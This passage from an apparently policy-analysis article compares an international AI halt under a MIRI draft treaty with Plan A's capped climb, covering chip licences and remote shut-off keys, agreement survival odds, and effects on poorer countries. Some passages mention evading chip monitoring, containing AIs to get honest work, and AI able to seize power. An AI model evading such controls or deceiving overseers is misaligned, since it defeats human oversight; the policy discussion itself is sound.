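Such licences would remove the main advantage of owning chips, which is that they keep working after an export ban. The length of the licence would determine how much notice the owner had before the chips stopped working. A one-year licence would give the ministry time to find another system, but a one-hour licence would leave it as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026.

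#### What exists and what is still design

Phones already have some of the features these controls require. Many run only approved operating systems, store fingerprint data securely on the device and can be made unusable if stolen. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI chips also had the hardware needed for a first version of the controls.

Scher and colleagues were more cautious. They thought current technology probably had weaknesses that would let chip owners evade the monitoring, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress. They expected controls that could resist secret cheating by a government to take another two to five years, or until late 2027 at the earliest. Fitting them to existing chips might take one or two years more, though less secure versions could be ready in months.

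The two accounts are compatible, because a phone has to resist a thief for a few days, while a chip meter has to resist a state that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. By MIRI's estimate, meters that rival governments could rely on are still being designed in December 2026, so a halt that began soon would have to depend on inspectors.

#### Who would hold the keys

Aguirre calls the key holder a "governor" and leaves open whether this would be a company, a national regulator or an international body. Scher and colleagues suggest several arrangements. In one, their executive council could remotely switch off chips whose use it could not verify. The council decides unanimously, so the United States and China would both have to agree before it shut down anyone's chips. In another, each of the two countries could permanently disable the other's clusters. In a third, several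 parties would have to approve every licence, so that they could stop the chips of a country that left the agreement.

That last arrangement would be risky for a small country if the approval had to be unanimous, because any one key holder could stop its chips by refusing to sign. The country would be better off if any three of five key holders could renew a licence, because three would then have to refuse before its hospitals lost their AI. If one of the five were from its own region, the country could also ask that key holder for help.

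### Whether to halt or keep climbing

The AI Futures Project calls a halt "Plan S" and takes it seriously as an alternative to Plan A. The group would prefer a halt if the agreement were likely to last and more capable AI would either do little for safety research or create dangers that outweighed its help. The opposite conditions would favour raising AI capabilities up to a cap. The group leans towards this option because it thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

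Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, puts the chance that an international slowdown would dissolve or become badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%. If the risk stayed the same, an agreement would have these chances of surviving intact:

| Length of the agreement | If the five-year risk is 35% | If the five-year risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 65% | 60% |
| 10 years | 42% | 36% |
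| 30 years | 8% | 5% |

These odds are terrible for a halt of several decades and poor even for Plan A, which needs about ten years. The risk might fall once inspectors had settled in and both governments were used to the rules, or it might rise as memories of the original danger faded.

Lifland argues that if an agreement failed after three years, a climb would at least have produced three years of safety research aided by better AI. A halt would have produced less research in the same time. Lifland also thinks better AI might help stabilise the agreement, though it could equally destabilise it. If agreements were very durable, Lifland would rate the two plans about equal, with the halt perhaps ahead.

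Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the necessary safety research in time. The first human-level AIs might not be able to work out how to make a superintelligence share human aims. More capable AIs would be more likely to succeed but more dangerous to build. People would also need to trust these AIs or contain them well enough to get honest work from them. The group thinks the approach might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but calls it an irresponsible gamble.

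Safety methods are also difficult to test. Researchers can try a method many times on AI that is too weak to seize power, but the first time they use it on AI that could, a failure might be irreversible. Plan A would give them more capable AIs to practise on, which should make the jump from one to the other smaller but would not remove it.

Halting also requires fewer difficult decisions. Governments would have to enforce a ban on large training runs, whereas under Plan A they would have to keep judging which new techniques were safe while companies pressed them to approve more. Lifland agrees that the early years of a halt would be harder to mess up. One supporter of a halt cited human cloning as a technology the world has largely left alone. But cloning was much easier to give up because it offers governments no military advantage and companies no trillion-dollar market.

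A halt might also do less damage if it collapsed. Forethought's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A's huge stock of chips would apply less strongly, because the MIRI draft lets the council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. Existing chips would remain, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country might use them to break out quickly. Destroying the chips and factories could force such a country to spend ten years or more rebuilding, but the group judged that good monitoring would make destroying them unnecessary.

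In a discussion of Plan A, a reader proposed dismantling the chip industry in this way. Someone replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that hidden chips would be a bigger problem. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would face rivals with far more computing power and better AI. If everyone else had stopped, the same project could slowly gain a decisive lead.

The two sides disagree less than this argument suggests. Plan A begins with a pause, and the MIRI group would eventually allow superintelligence if people learned to build it safely. The kind of halt that Plan A finds most appealing would last at least three to five years, followed by a slow increase in AI capabilities. Both plans also need a register of chips, working inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments could start on all of these before deciding how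 long the halt should last.

### What the rest of the world would gain and give up

For countries without a frontier lab, the two plans would have quite different effects.

| | Halt under the MIRI draft | Capped climb under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Existing models, with few improvements | Better models until the mid-2030s |
| Downloadable models | Existing ones stay fairly close to the best | No new ones after 2030, and old ones fall far behind |
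| Chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents without registration, more under inspection | Registration, inspection and halt switches |
| Say in the rules | Recommendations to a council of two | A vote weighted by "bargaining clout" |
| Share of AI income | None promised | Some, in Alexander's account, by no stated formula |

The main benefit of a halt would be protection against being cut off from AI. If training stopped now, the best downloadable models would stay only months behind the frontier. A government with a copy of Kimi and the chips to run it would have an AI almost as good as any it could rent, so a threat to withdraw Fable 5.2 would be much less serious. Under Plan A, the same copy would be nearly useless for demanding work by the late 2030s, and the government would depend on whoever ran the guarded data centres.

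A halt would also give network defenders more time to repair software. Attackers could keep the hacking models that are already public, but they would not get much better ones. If AI development continued, both sides might get better tools, but poor countries might be the last to get the defensive ones.

Countries could still adapt existing AI to their own needs. The MIRI draft allows anyone in a member state to retrain a model without permission using up to 10^22 operations, which takes about a week on 16 H100s. That could be enough to improve a model's Khmer or teach it Sierra Leone's school curriculum.

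But a halt would give up whatever better AI could do for medicine, farming and growth. If Plan A is even partly right about the growth and cures it describes for the 2030s, a long halt would lead to many more deaths, most of them probably in poor countries, where more people die of things that money and medicine could prevent. Astral Codex Ten also warns of pandemics and nuclear war during a long delay, and would accept a wait of decades but not centuries.

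A short halt would harm poor countries much less. The field trials showed that people get far less from existing AI when they lack training, support and reliable devices. Governments could spend three to five years on those problems and still have plenty to gain from the models of 2026. After that, the longer a halt lasted, the more poor countries would lose by going without better models.
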